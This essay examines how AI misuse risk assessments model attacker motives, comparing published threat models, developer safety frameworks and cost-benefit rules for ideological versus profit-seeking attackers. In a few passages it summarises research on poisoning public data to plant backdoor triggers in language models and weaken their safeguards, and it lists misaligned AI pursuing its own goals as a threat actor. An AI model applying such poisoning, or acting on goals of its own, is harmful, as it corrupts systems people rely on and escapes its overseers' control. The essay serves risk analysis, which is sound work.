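# Modelling ideologically motivated attackers in AI misuse risk assessments

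## Where the attacker's motive enters a threat model

An AI misuse risk assessment estimates how much harm people could do by deliberately using an AI system for harmful ends, such as breaking into computer networks or making weapons. AI developers, governments and independent researchers all write these assessments, and developers use them to decide whether to release a model and what protections to put around it. Every assessment makes assumptions about the attacker, whether stated or not. The natural assumption that the attacker is a criminal who wants money and stops when crime is no longer profitable fits badly when the attacker acts for a political, religious or other cause and will accept poor odds, no income, and prison or death.

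Suppose two people ask the same chatbot to help them write software that would lock up a research hospital's computers. One wants a ransom, and the other wants the hospital to stop its experiments on animals. Their messages could be identical, and a test of the chatbot's capabilities would give the same result for both, but what they do next should differ. If the chatbot refuses, the extortionist can weigh the trouble of getting round the refusal against other ways of making money, including extorting a law firm instead. The campaigner is less likely to switch because she chose this hospital for its experiments. The extortionist also needs a victim who can pay and who believes that paying will bring the files back, which puts some limit on the damage. The campaigner doesn't have that reason to hold back, although she may have others, such as horror at the thought of harming patients. Both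 risk prison, but he has to expect enough money to justify the risk, while she may have already accepted it.

Motive does not predict persistence with certainty. Some extortionists are stubborn, and some ideologically motivated attackers give up at the first obstacle. An assessor still needs to record a different expected level of persistence for each group, because the numbers in the assessment depend on it.

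### The basic terms

A *threat model* is a structured account of who might misuse a system, how they might do it, and what harm could result. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes threat modelling as finding concrete, plausible ways threat actors could cause severe harm with a powerful system, and it lists the kind of actor as one of the questions to consider. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving cyber defenders privileged access to AI, has a fuller list for cyberattacks that includes motives and incentives as well as capabilities.

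*Baseline risk* is the expected harm if the AI system being assessed were not available. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from NIST, the US standards agency, compares the system with the tools attackers already have, including other AI models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a baseline in which attackers gain little or nothing from AI. If older models already help attackers, a new one will look more dangerous against the second baseline than against the first.

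*Uplift* is the increase over the baseline that comes from AI. The word can mean an increase in what an actor can do or an increase in expected harm, so an assessment has to specify which. A chatbot might double a novice's score on a laboratory task but add nothing to expected harm if no novice wants to cause that harm. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues distinguish a higher chance of success ("efficacy uplift"), more attacks ("volume uplift") and the ability to attack bigger and better-defended victims ("target uplift").

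A *safeguard* is a measure that stops, slows or detects misuse, such as a refusal, a filter, an identity check or an account ban. Some safeguards block an attempt outright, while others work partly by *deterrence*, discouraging an attack by threatening punishment or making failure likely. The attacker may respond to either kind with *substitution*, a switch to another method or target. The extortionist who moves on to the law firm has substituted a target. The campaigner might instead keep the hospital as her target but switch from software to explosives, which would make hers a *conventional attack*, one that uses guns, knives, vehicles or explosives. Many AI assessments concentrate on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (*CBRN*) weapons, and an assessment with that scope would count her switch as a prevented attack.

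### The formula and an example

Most quantitative threat models come down to a multiplication:

**expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × harm per success**

Murray and colleagues use these four factors in nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack. Multiplying the first two gives the *attempt rate*, the number of serious attempts per year. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) starts from the attempt rate, so it has three factors for terrorism, a form it describes as standard. The four-factor version is more useful here because a hundred people who each try once call for different safeguards than one person who tries a hundred times.

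Suppose a country has 100 extortionists and 5 campaigners of the kind described above, and a new AI model doubles each attacker's chance of success. The developer then adds an identity check, which blocks nobody but would let the police trace a user after an attack. The extortionists decide that the model's help is not worth the risk of being traced and go back to their old methods, but the campaigners accept that the police will find them and keep using the model.

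| Group and situation | Actors | Attempts per actor per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionists, no AI | 100 | 10 | 5% | $200,000 | $10 million |
| Extortionists, AI | 100 | 10 | 10% | $200,000 | $20 million |
| Extortionists, AI with identity check | 100 | 10 | 5% | $200,000 | $10 million |
| Campaigners, no AI | 5 | 2 | 5% | $4 million | $2 million |
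| Campaigners, AI | 5 | 2 | 10% | $4 million | $4 million |
| Campaigners, AI with identity check | 5 | 2 | 10% | $4 million | $4 million |

The baseline expected harm is $12 million a year. Without the identity check, AI raises it to $24 million, an uplift of $12 million. With the check, the total is $14 million, and five people account for all of the remaining $2 million uplift. An assessor who assumed that everyone responds to the check as the extortionists do would report zero uplift.

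Combining the groups can also distort the baseline. The unweighted average of the two figures for harm per success is $2.1 million. Applying it to all 1,010 yearly attempts at a 5% success rate gives about $106 million instead of $12 million. A correctly weighted average would give the right baseline, but it still would not show which group the check did not affect.

### Which terms motive can change

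NIST advises developers to consider attackers' motivations, willingness and capacity, as well as how many attackers there may be. These considerations overlap in the formula.

The number of actors is the number of people who both want to do the harm and think they can. Motive mostly affects the first condition, and AI mostly affects the second. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) separates a model's technical capabilities from the outside factors that lead attackers to adopt it. The first such factor is cost: if AI makes an existing operation much cheaper, financially motivated attackers will probably adopt it. A lower cost may also bring an attack within reach of a campaigner with little money, but she does not expect to profit, so cost is a weaker guide to whether she will attack.

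*Persistence* is how much time, money and danger an actor will accept before giving up. OASIS (2025), the standards body behind STIX, a common format for sharing descriptions of attackers between security teams, says that "motivation shapes the intensity and the persistence of an attack". Its example is a vandal out for notoriety, who may mount an intense attack and then quickly lose interest. Persistence can raise an attempt's chance of success as well as the number of attempts, so a threat model that counts only attempts misses part of its effect. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that a patient attacker can wait for good conditions, scout the target, and learn from failures, all of which make success more likely. Someone who spends half a year preparing an attack she expects to die in will make at most one attempt, so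 her persistence affects only how likely that attempt is to work.

Motive also influences the choice of target, which affects both of the last two terms. An extortionist looks for victims who are badly defended and able to pay. An ideological attacker may choose a particular embassy, company or congregation because of what it stands for, and that target may be well guarded. The ideological attacker could then be less likely to succeed than the extortionist, even if she is more capable.

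The label "ideological" misleads most easily about how much harm an attacker wants, because it suggests someone who wants as many deaths as possible. Kempkey and colleagues count the lack of desire for a catastrophic attack as a separate barrier. Terrorist groups with close ties to a local population depend on it for recruits, resources and legitimacy, and indiscriminate killing would put all three at risk. A draft on an OASIS mailing list similarly distinguishes activists, whose attacks can be severe but who generally do not intend injury and loss of life, from terrorists, who seek both. The unit of harm also matters. Murray and colleagues measure harm in US dollars for simplicity, which is reasonable for ransomware. But an attack meant to kill a few people and frighten millions could look minor in dollars even if it achieved everything the attacker wanted.

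The terms that motive affects most directly are also among the hardest to estimate. When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change each factor in one of their models, the answers varied much more for the number of actors, the number of attempts and the damage than for probabilities. This is partly because counts have no upper limit, unlike probabilities, which cannot exceed one. An assessor should still expect wide ranges for these terms.

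### Kinds of motive, and how they mix

Four categories of attacker cover most of what an assessment needs. An *ideological actor* is a person or group attacking mainly for a political, religious or other cause and not for money. A *profit-seeking actor* attacks when it expects to gain more money than the attack costs. A *state-directed actor* works on the instructions of a government, which picks the targets and bears much of the harm if an attack fails. A *personal-grievance actor* wants to avenge a real or imagined wrong, and the target can usually be inferred from that wrong. OASIS lists revenge as a motive and adds that current and former employees who seek it may have extensive inside knowledge to use in an attack.

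The state-directed category describes who gives the orders rather than why the attacker acts, and an officer in a government hacking unit may be there for the salary. The category is still useful because state-directed attackers face different consequences if they fail. *AI Integrity* (2026), which deals with attacks on AI systems themselves, includes a table of threat actors that lists the consequences of getting caught: diplomatic repercussions and possible sanctions for a nation state, criminal prosecution for an insider, and military retaliation or prosecution for a terrorist. How much each of them minds those consequences depends heavily on motive.

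A *lone actor* plans and carries out an attack without direction from a group, and can have any motive except following a state's orders. Lone actors often have some outside contact, which creates opportunities for *leakage*, the disclosure of their intent to other people before the attack.

Real attackers do not fit neatly into categories of motive. An armed group may kidnap people for ransom and spend the money on its political campaign. A man who hates his former employer may pick up an ideology online a few weeks before he attacks, and afterwards nobody can be sure how much the ideology mattered. The STIX format lets an analyst record one primary motive and several secondary ones, which may matter as much, or nearly as much, as the primary one. The analyst can also list individuals' personal motives separately from their organisation's goals. In the standard, OASIS notes that terrorist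 organisations typically have to raise much of their budget through crime, and suggests that personal reward may matter more to people who break the law, since it is hard to do so purely for altruistic reasons. A data standard is weak evidence for a claim about psychology, but the suggestion is a fair reason to be wary of taking a manifesto at face value.

So the categories are modelling choices. Two attackers need separate rows in the calculation only if they would respond differently to something in it, such as a lower price, a refusal or a higher chance of arrest. The kidnapping group probably needs two rows, because it looks for families who can pay ransoms but chooses the targets of the attacks they fund according to its cause. The rows are linked, because a safeguard that cuts the ransom income leaves less money for the attacks. For the man with the grievance, an assessor can run the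 calculation twice, treating his motive first as grievance and then as ideology. If the same safeguards come out best both times, the assessor doesn't need to decide between the two labels.

### Motive is not skill

Assessments often merge what attackers want with what they can do. A phrase like "low-skilled actor" describes only ability, but readers tend to assume the attacker's other traits. The STIX format has separate fields for motive, skill and resources. OASIS explains that even skill and resources are separate because a brilliant attacker may have almost no resources and a clumsy one may have those of an organised crime ring. The table in *AI Integrity* also has separate columns, but it gives each actor only one row, so each motive is paired with a single skill level. Terrorists, for example, are listed with moderate capability and tight budgets. That may be right on average, but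 the table has no row for a highly skilled terrorist.

Zhang builds attacker profiles from six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. Zhang deliberately limits these to measures of capacity because the profiles are meant to help evaluators design realistic tests. Motive appears in the descriptions of the two worked examples. One is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology who works alone for one to six months, with a shared university laboratory and less than $1,000. The other is a group of five criminals with at least $50,000 and a time horizon of a week or less, because they want a quick payoff.

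If the same researcher, with the same training, laboratory, budget and time, wanted to sell what he makes, all six entries could stay the same. But he would need a buyer, he would have more reason to avoid prison, and the number of people like him would depend on a market rather than on the appeal of a cause. Three of the four terms in the formula could therefore change without any change in capacity.

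Motive and skill affect each other over time. Someone who will spend months on an attack can learn things that a less committed person never would. AI can supply some of that skill without months of work. Kempkey and colleagues expect AI help with planning to enlarge the pool of capable attackers, while major physical obstacles remain. The people AI adds to that pool have the knowledge to attack, so if they don't, the physical obstacles are part of the reason and a lack of desire to attack is much of the rest.

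## Auditing what existing assessments assume about motive

Few assessors start from nothing. Most take over a threat model from a research group, a developer or a regulator, along with its assumptions about attackers. Four questions bring out most of those assumptions:

1. Have the authors stated what the attacker wants, or do readers have to infer it?
2. In what unit do they count harm?
3. Which actors drop out because their attacks are rare or do not pay?
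4. Does a committed actor with little skill appear anywhere?

Assessors can leave out motive when they are testing whether a chatbot can troubleshoot a laboratory procedure. Leaving it out becomes a mistake if they go on to estimate how many attackers there are, or conclude that account bans will deter them, because both depend on what attackers want. The question about committed novices is needed because scales of attacker capability tend to pair low skill with little time, and an ideological attacker may have years.

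### Nine models of cyberattack

Murray and colleagues published enough detail about their nine models for an outsider to check each choice. They defined every scenario by its actor, target and method of attack, or "vector". They classified actors by operational capacity, using a scale from the US research organisation RAND that runs from OC1 (amateur attempts) to OC5 (top-priority operations by the most capable states). They considered adding intent as a further dimension but decided that it "can be determined from the actor and vector". To narrow the list to nine scenarios, they favoured attacks with a long record and dropped those that seemed unrealistic, would barely benefit from AI, or closely resembled another.

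The scenario summaries in their appendix do include intent. In five of the nine scenarios, the attacker wants money, from invoice fraud, extortion over stolen data, the sale of stolen logins, or ransomware against small or large companies. In a sixth, the attacker floods websites with traffic to knock them offline and may ask for a ransom. In two more, highly capable teams of the kind states run sabotage electricity grids, and in the last, a state unit steals weapons designs. Hacktivists, people who hack for a political cause, are mentioned only in a remark about who might suffer data theft.

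That remark shows the weakness of inferring intent from actor and method. The data thief in the model buys stolen passwords, copies an organisation's files and threatens to release them unless the organisation pays. A hacktivist of the same capacity could get the files in the same way and publish them without asking for anything. The harm would then no longer depend on whether the victim pays, but almost everything else in the model would stay the same.

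Murray and colleagues estimated that AI from late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in invoice fraud by amateurs. Losses fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, which the researchers put down partly to a quirk of their estimating method. A hypothetical AI that could complete every task in two hacking benchmarks raised losses more than the 2025 systems did. Human experts gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, the estimates came from a language model answering in the character of five invented experts. The model also estimated the scenario given to the human experts, whose estimated increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

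None of the formula's four factors was the main driver in every scenario. Attempts per actor was never the largest contributor, and the language model's reasons included a greater risk of detection by the police and a lack of infrastructure for running more attacks. Poor infrastructure would limit any attacker, but fear of detection mostly deters people who want to stay free and keep earning, so that reason applies poorly to someone who has accepted prison. Policing would still limit how often they could try, because arrest would end their campaign.

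The capacity scale causes a similar problem. RAND designed it for operations, and Murray and colleagues converted it into a scale of actors. Skill, time and money rise together on it. The OC1 fraudster has limited expertise, several days and up to $1,000, while the OC3 group behind the website-flooding attack is comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. The conversion is harmless for a fraudster who moves on after a few days, but it leaves no place for an amateur who spends two years on one target.

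The filtering stage excludes rare attackers. Murray and colleagues removed hobby hackers attacking critical infrastructure because such people generally lack the ability. That is sensible for the baseline, but AI could give them the ability. They acknowledge this difficulty, using the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. If nobody attempts this today, the baseline is zero and multiplying it still gives zero, so an assessor has to estimate the absolute number of attempts without historical data.

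Even the sabotage scenarios, where an ideological actor seems most likely to appear, give attackers a state's reasons for restraint. These attackers want to damage public confidence in the grid without provoking full-scale retaliation. A group that hoped for retaliation, or had no territory to lose, could use the same access to do more harm. Murray and colleagues also warn that damage per attack probably has a fat tail, meaning that rare disasters account for much of the expected harm. They note that they asked experts about averages instead of modelling those disasters separately, an omission that matters most for attackers who are trying to cause one.

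An assessor can correct some of this without rebuilding the models. To add a hacktivist to the data-theft scenario, she can keep the estimates for the technical steps, since the tools are the same. She replaces the number of extortionists with an estimate of the number of hacktivists, and assumes that they choose targets by their connection to the cause and publish the files they steal. If the total barely changes, the original model was good enough for her purpose.

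### Assessments that start from other attackers

Dave Banerjee and Onni Aarne made nearly the opposite selection in *AI Integrity*. They study secret tampering with AI models, such as planting text in public data so that a model trained on it misbehaves when given a trigger phrase. They set profit-seeking groups aside because ransomware or data theft would earn more for less effort. *AI Integrity* does consider a potentially lucrative attack, in which someone buys shares and then biases the models that investment funds rely on towards those shares. But the effect on trading would be hard to predict, regulators watch for unusual trades, and simpler frauds are available. The remaining attackers are states, insiders, terrorists, and AI systems pursuing goals of their own.

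A risk model that included only profitable attacks would have missed all four. Banerjee and Aarne rate terrorists as moderately likely to attempt such an attack but less likely than states to succeed, since limited skill would restrict them to crude poisoning of public data, which developers can detect more easily. Some of their evidence makes crude poisoning look more feasible. They report that a security researcher, working alone, weakened the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by placing text in public code repositories. They also cite an Anthropic experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The researcher was not a novice, and neither result shows that a novice could corrupt a leading model today. But an attack that needs a few hundred documents is within the means of a patient person with little money.

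Banerjee and Aarne's insider category should be split by motive. They group ideologues with recruits of foreign intelligence services and employees with grudges, and count severe legal consequences as some deterrent for all of them. The deterrent should be assessed separately for each group, because an ideologue who expects to go to prison has less to lose from it than a recruit who spies for money.

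Kempkey and colleagues start from an outcome, catastrophic terrorism, and ask whether wars other than those between great powers make it worse. They judge whether each of three routes by which such wars could do so would raise the attempt rate, the success rate and the severity of attacks. They rate likelihood using the UK intelligence services' probability yardstick, in which a "realistic possibility" means roughly 40 to 50% and "likely" roughly 55 to 75%.

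| Route | Attempt rate | Success rate | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills learned in war zones, now | Unlikely to rise | Likely | Unlikely |
| Skills learned in war zones, with more advanced AI | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility |
| AI help with planning, now | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Unlikely |
| AI help with planning, with more advanced AI | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility |
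| AI help with coordination between groups, in future | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility |

These ratings express confidence that a factor will rise at all. A "highly likely" increase could be tiny, so the ratings can't go straight into the formula. They also depend on the assumption that armed groups obtain sufficiently capable AI.

The low rating for attempts from war-zone skills rests on the assumption that combat experience makes people better at attacks without making them want to attack, which may not be justified. Kempkey and colleagues cite research by the political scientist Thomas Hegghammer, who found that at most one in nine Western jihadists who fought abroad later joined a plot at home. One in nine is far higher than the rate in the general population. But people who travel to a war are unusually committed before they leave, so the figure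 does not show that fighting made them want to attack.

This model does include committed novices, people without training or organisational support who could get planning help from AI. Kempkey and colleagues explain that a chatbot might help them more than a manual would because it can answer follow-up questions, and that unlike a human mentor, it is not another person who might inform on the plot. Their argument is weakest where it moves from ordinary violence to catastrophe. Much of their evidence concerns conventional attacks, including drone attacks by Mexican cartels, which rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. They concede that only human skill has spread so far and that extending the argument to AI is an inference.

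### Company frameworks and the EU code

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which AI capabilities would require stronger safeguards. Zhang collected the descriptions of CBRN and cyber attackers in twelve developers' frameworks as of April 2026. Most of the descriptions concern skill, resources or both, and several frameworks have no description. None of the quoted passages mentions money as a motive.

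Some of the more specific attacker descriptions are hard to match to a motive. Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, describes an attacker with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing power to break critical infrastructure. A profit-seeker would need a way to earn the money back, and few ideologically motivated undergraduates have $1 million to spend. The description might fit someone recruited by a wealthy sponsor, but there are surely few such people. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, comes closest to mentioning persistence when it refers to "even a determined actor".

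The omission affects testing. Zhang points out that an evaluator has to decide whether to count a task as solved if the AI succeeds once in 5 tries or once in 100. The right threshold depends on the attacker's persistence and budget, so an evaluator who has no view on persistence can only guess at it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July version, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. One covers AI that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds (such as an undergraduate science degree) to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. The other covers AI that could stand in for world-leading specialists on a well-resourced team (for example, one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs), and concerns weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. Both thresholds define people by what they can do. Yet Anthropic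 also recommends that developers argue that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". That argument requires an estimate of how many people would try to cause such harm, which cannot be derived from their skills alone.

The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic says it concentrates on the most severe harms and deals with others through its usage policy and separate research. Its risk reports follow the same priorities. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, lists three threat models in the August 2026 report: misaligned AI, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, counts four and says that two ratings rose, neither above "low". The counts probably differ because Anthropic numbers its chemical and biological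 threat models separately, as it did in an earlier risk report.

A label based on capacity omits motive, which mattered in a lapse disclosed in the August report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes eleven months in which the filters did not run on conversations with about 50,000 contractors. Many of the firms that vetted those contractors could not have stopped "even CB-1 threat actors", a label that apparently refers to the lower of the two thresholds. The danger depended heavily on whether any of the 50,000 wanted a bioweapon. If one person in a million does, the expected number among the contractors is 0.05, and if one in ten thousand does, it is five. Testing the model's capabilities won't help determine which rate is right.

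OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) is more explicit. In the passages that Zhang quotes, its CBRN attackers include novices, experts and "terrorists", while its cyber attackers include "professional hackers". OpenAI defines severe harm as either the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so it counts harm to people as well as financial loss, but only on a very large scale. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) refers to "low to medium resourced actors" for CBRN and "well-resourced state actors" for cyber. It adds that the people a model would help most with CBRN are unlikely to be able to steal it, which is again a judgement about ability.

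The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It requires those with the most capable models to assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For the first two, the concern is that AI will lower the barriers for malicious actors or increase the damage they can do. The word "malicious" covers every motive, including greed and martyrdom. A developer could probably meet the code's requirements on cyber offence with a threat model that includes only criminals and states, because developers largely choose which actors to consider. Zhang observes more generally that governments have so far mostly enforced transparency about these risks and left their technical treatment to developers.

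### Terrorists in biology, profit in cyber

The frameworks only partly support the suspicion that biological threat models assume attackers are terrorists while cyber models assume they seek profit. OpenAI's wording fits the pattern, although a professional hacker may work for a government. Google DeepMind describes attackers mainly by their resources in both domains. Anthropic describes them by skill and resources for chemical and biological weapons, and has no cyber threshold to compare. The assumption about profit is much clearer in Murray and colleagues' models because they favour common cyberattacks, which are mostly crimes for money.

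Assessments of biological misuse build in an assumption about motive through the size of the harm they consider. Defining the threat as a weapon with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 largely rules out profit-seekers, because a pandemic is a poor way to make money. The definition also excludes many terrorists, including groups that could lose local support by killing indiscriminately. A model of biological risk can therefore be right about the broad category of attacker but still overcount the people in it.

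Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes cyber and other misuse with a wider mix of motives than profit alone. According to WDBO, a Florida radio station, the actors ranged from spyware vendors and "politically motivated individuals" to state-sponsored propagandists. A risk model that included only criminals would therefore be incomplete, though the cases cannot show how common each motive is, because Anthropic selected them for being notable and new.

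Some researchers at Anthropic also question ranking attackers by skill. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared real AI-assisted attacks with a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. They found patterns that challenge the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication or range of techniques shows how much risk they pose.

### Conventional attacks or the worst case

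Ryan Brobst, an analyst at the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues that AI developers have the wrong priorities. In *Overlooking the obvious*, a 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense, he writes that they have concentrated on weapons of mass destruction while terrorists kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives. CBRN attacks have been rare, and many bombings have killed more people than the worst chemical attack by terrorists. He points to developers' hiring of CBRN specialists, their grants and their risk reports, and finds little comparable effort on conventional weapons.

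His argument depends on how much a lack of information limits conventional attackers. He says that many attacks fail because of incompetence and poor logistics, and that AI can help attackers with both. He compares the San Bernardino shooting of 2015, which killed 14 people, with the Paris attacks of the same year, which killed 130, and attributes most of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics. He makes the same comparison between the Boston Marathon bombing and the much deadlier Oklahoma City bombing. If AI made even a few attackers as capable as those behind the deadlier attacks, considerably more people would die. Terrorists have already consulted chatbots, but these cases don't by themselves show that the chatbots increased the harm.

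The comparisons support Brobst's argument less than he wants. Two people carried out the San Bernardino shooting, whereas several coordinated teams attacked Paris, and some of their members had fought in Syria. A chatbot cannot supply accomplices or combat experience. Kempkey and colleagues also note that bomb-making instructions have been easy to find for decades without sophisticated attacks becoming much more common, because getting materials and carrying out the plan remained difficult. Brobst replies that easier access makes people more likely to use information even when it was already public. That is plausible, but he does not estimate how much more likely.

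According to the Global Terrorism Index, which Kempkey and colleagues cite, 98% of terrorism deaths occur in countries already in conflict. Armed groups fighting in wars therefore caused most of the thousands of deaths that Brobst mentions. This supports his worry about militants using AI to translate the manuals of captured weapons, but it makes the total a poor guide to what lone attackers elsewhere would do with a chatbot.

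The case for putting severity first is that one successful attack could outweigh everything else. If conventional terrorism kills 8,000 people a year and AI raises that number by a quarter, AI adds 2,000 deaths a year. COVID-19 caused about 7 million reported deaths, so AI would add as many expected deaths if it raised the yearly chance of a deliberate pandemic on that scale by about 1 in 3,500. An increase of 1 in 1,000 would make the added biological threat three and a half times as large as the conventional one, while an increase of 1 in 100,000 would make the conventional threat almost thirty times as large. Nobody can estimate the increase precisely enough to say which threat is larger.

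Developers have other reasons to focus on the worst case. Society can recover more easily from even a terrible bombing than from a pandemic, and specialist help with a biological weapon is harder to find elsewhere than help with a gun. Safeguards on conventional weapons would also affect hunters, miners, soldiers, historians and translators, who far outnumber the people with a legitimate use for detailed advice on dangerous pathogens. These are good reasons to give biological weapons the strictest safeguards, but not to leave conventional attacks out of an assessment, especially since an attacker stopped by a biological safeguard may turn to a bomb instead.

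Brobst asks developers to give conventional threats similar importance, hire experts in them, and weigh the probability of an attack as well as its size. He also wants stricter safeguards on advice about weapons systems, and cooperation with the police to find suspicious accounts even when no single conversation breaks the rules. His claim that developers neglect conventional threats is too broad, at least for Anthropic, whose September 2026 threat report includes conventional weapons development among seven areas of misuse. But Anthropic found that misuse after release, and its scaling policy has no threshold for conventional threats that could trigger stronger safeguards beforehand. Much of the remaining disagreement would disappear if assessors estimated conventional and CBRN attacks separately, counted deaths from both, and let decision-makers choose how much extra weight to give catastrophe.

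### Findings

| Assessment | Motive | Unit of harm | Who drops out | Committed actor with little skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues | Inferred from actor and method; five of nine seek money | US dollars | Most hacktivists; amateurs attacking infrastructure | Absent; little skill comes with little time |
| *AI Integrity* | Stated for each actor | No common unit | Profit-seeking groups | Partly present, as terrorists with limited skill |
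| Kempkey and colleagues | Terrorism, with lack of desire as a barrier | Severity, in words | Attackers who want limited harm | Present, through AI help with planning |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | None for weapons thresholds | Catastrophe; COVID-19 scale for the higher threshold | Conventional attackers; most cyber attackers | Little skill present, commitment absent |
| OpenAI's framework | "Terrorists" for CBRN; "professional hackers" for cyber | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Attackers who cause less harm than that | Novices present, commitment absent |
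| Google DeepMind's framework | None for CBRN; state actors for cyber | Severe harm | Attackers who cause smaller harms | Low resources present, commitment absent |
| EU code of practice | "Malicious" | Systemic risk | Conventional attackers, unless the developer adds them | Novices implied by lower barriers, commitment absent |

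## Describing what an ideological actor wants and will risk

To add commitment to a threat model, an assessor needs some way of saying when a person would think an attack worth trying. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, offer a simple rule. Attackers strike only when they expect to gain more than they spend:

**attack if chance of success × gain > cost**

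Guo and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the attacker gains exactly what the victim loses. This is roughly true of theft, but not when a campaigner wants to stop a hospital's animal experiments, because the hospital's financial losses are a poor measure of how much she values stopping them.

The rule also leaves out punishment, which Guo and colleagues mention only in a remark that harsher penalties might eventually deter attackers. The economist Gary Becker had included it decades earlier in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published 1968), which assumes that people commit an offence if they expect it to benefit them more than spending the same time and resources on something else. Punishment lowers that expected benefit by an amount that depends on how likely conviction is and how bad the offender would find the sentence, expressed in money. Becker counts the gain from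 a crime as "monetary plus psychic", so the satisfaction of advancing a cause can go into the same calculation as a ransom.

For a threat model, a simplified version is enough:

**attack if chance of success × value of success − cost − weight × expected penalty > 0**

The expected penalty is the chance of punishment multiplied by how bad a typical person would find it, measured in dollars. The weight is 1 for someone who minds punishment as much as a typical person does and 0 for someone who doesn't mind it at all. Becker needs no separate weight because he already measures punishment in the offender's own terms. A separate weight lets an assessor make one estimate of how effective the police are, use it for every actor, and vary only the weight.

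### A worked example

Suppose an attack costs $100,000 in money and time, and AI raises its chance of success from 5% to 15%. A profit-seeker would gain $1 million from success, while an ideological actor values it at $5 million. The expected penalty, where it applies, is $200,000.

| Actor | Expected payoff without AI | Expected payoff with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Profit-seeker, no penalty | −$50,000 | +$50,000 |
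| Profit-seeker, full weight on penalty | −$250,000 | −$150,000 |
| Ideological actor, ignores penalty | +$150,000 | +$650,000 |
| Ideological actor, full weight on penalty | −$50,000 | +$450,000 |

The profit-seeker attacks only if he has AI and faces no penalty. The ideological actor who ignores punishment attacks in every case. AI triples her chance of success but does not change her decision. If she gave punishment full weight, she would attack only if she had AI. AI would then have created an ideological attacker, and an assessor who assumed that committed people attack regardless could easily miss this.

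The weight does not have to be exact. Without AI, the ideological actor attacks if her weight is below 0.75, because at that weight the $200,000 penalty would cancel her $150,000 payoff. With AI, the weight would have to exceed 3.25 to deter her, so she attacks even if she dreads prison three times as much as a typical person does.

The $5 million stands for how much she would give up, in money, time and other things she cares about, to be certain of success. Nobody will pay it to her, and she may never have that much money, so she also needs to be able to afford the attack, which the rule does not check. The cost may not stop many people from carrying out physical attacks. According to *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, an online essay that reviews research on terrorists' motives, three quarters of a set of terrorist incidents in Europe cost less than $10,000 each.

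The rule uses the chance of success that the attacker believes he has, but expected harm depends on his actual chance. If a chatbot convinced the profit-seeker that his odds had risen to 15% when they were still 5%, he would attack and, on average, lose money. The chatbot would have increased the number of attempts without making any of them more likely to succeed. A test of its technical ability would not reveal this effect.

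People can be indifferent to prison itself and still mind what it interrupts, so not every terrorist should be given a weight of zero. Doing so would match a view that used to be common in Washington. Trager's *Deterring Terrorism* quotes President George W. Bush's administration as stating that traditional deterrence "will not work against a terrorist enemy". An activist might recruit and raise money for her movement, and value the work she would do over the next few years at $400,000. If she thinks an attack carries a 50% chance of arrest, she expects to lose $200,000 of that work, and she should behave like the actor who gives the penalty full weight. Someone who plans to die in the attack has already accepted the loss of that work.

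Guo and colleagues claim that attackers can repeat or adjust a failed attack "with minimal consequences". This is true of someone sending fraudulent emails from abroad, but not of someone who will probably die or go to prison on the first attempt.

### Whether terrorists weigh costs and benefits

Suicide attacks look like the hardest case for a rule of this kind, since it is difficult to name a gain that would make up for certain death. Berman and Laitin (2008), in *Religion, Terrorism and Public Goods*, argue that the choice can still be rational. The attacker may expect a reward in an afterlife, or care about his family or community and believe the attack will help them. They add that the second kind of attacker must have an exaggerated idea of what one bombing can achieve. The psychologist Ariel Merari, whose work they cite, interviewed Palestinians who had survived their own attempted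 suicide attacks and found that none gave religion or the afterlife as his main motive. Survivors may differ from those who died, but the finding is a reason not to infer an attacker's motive from the fact that he chose a suicide attack.

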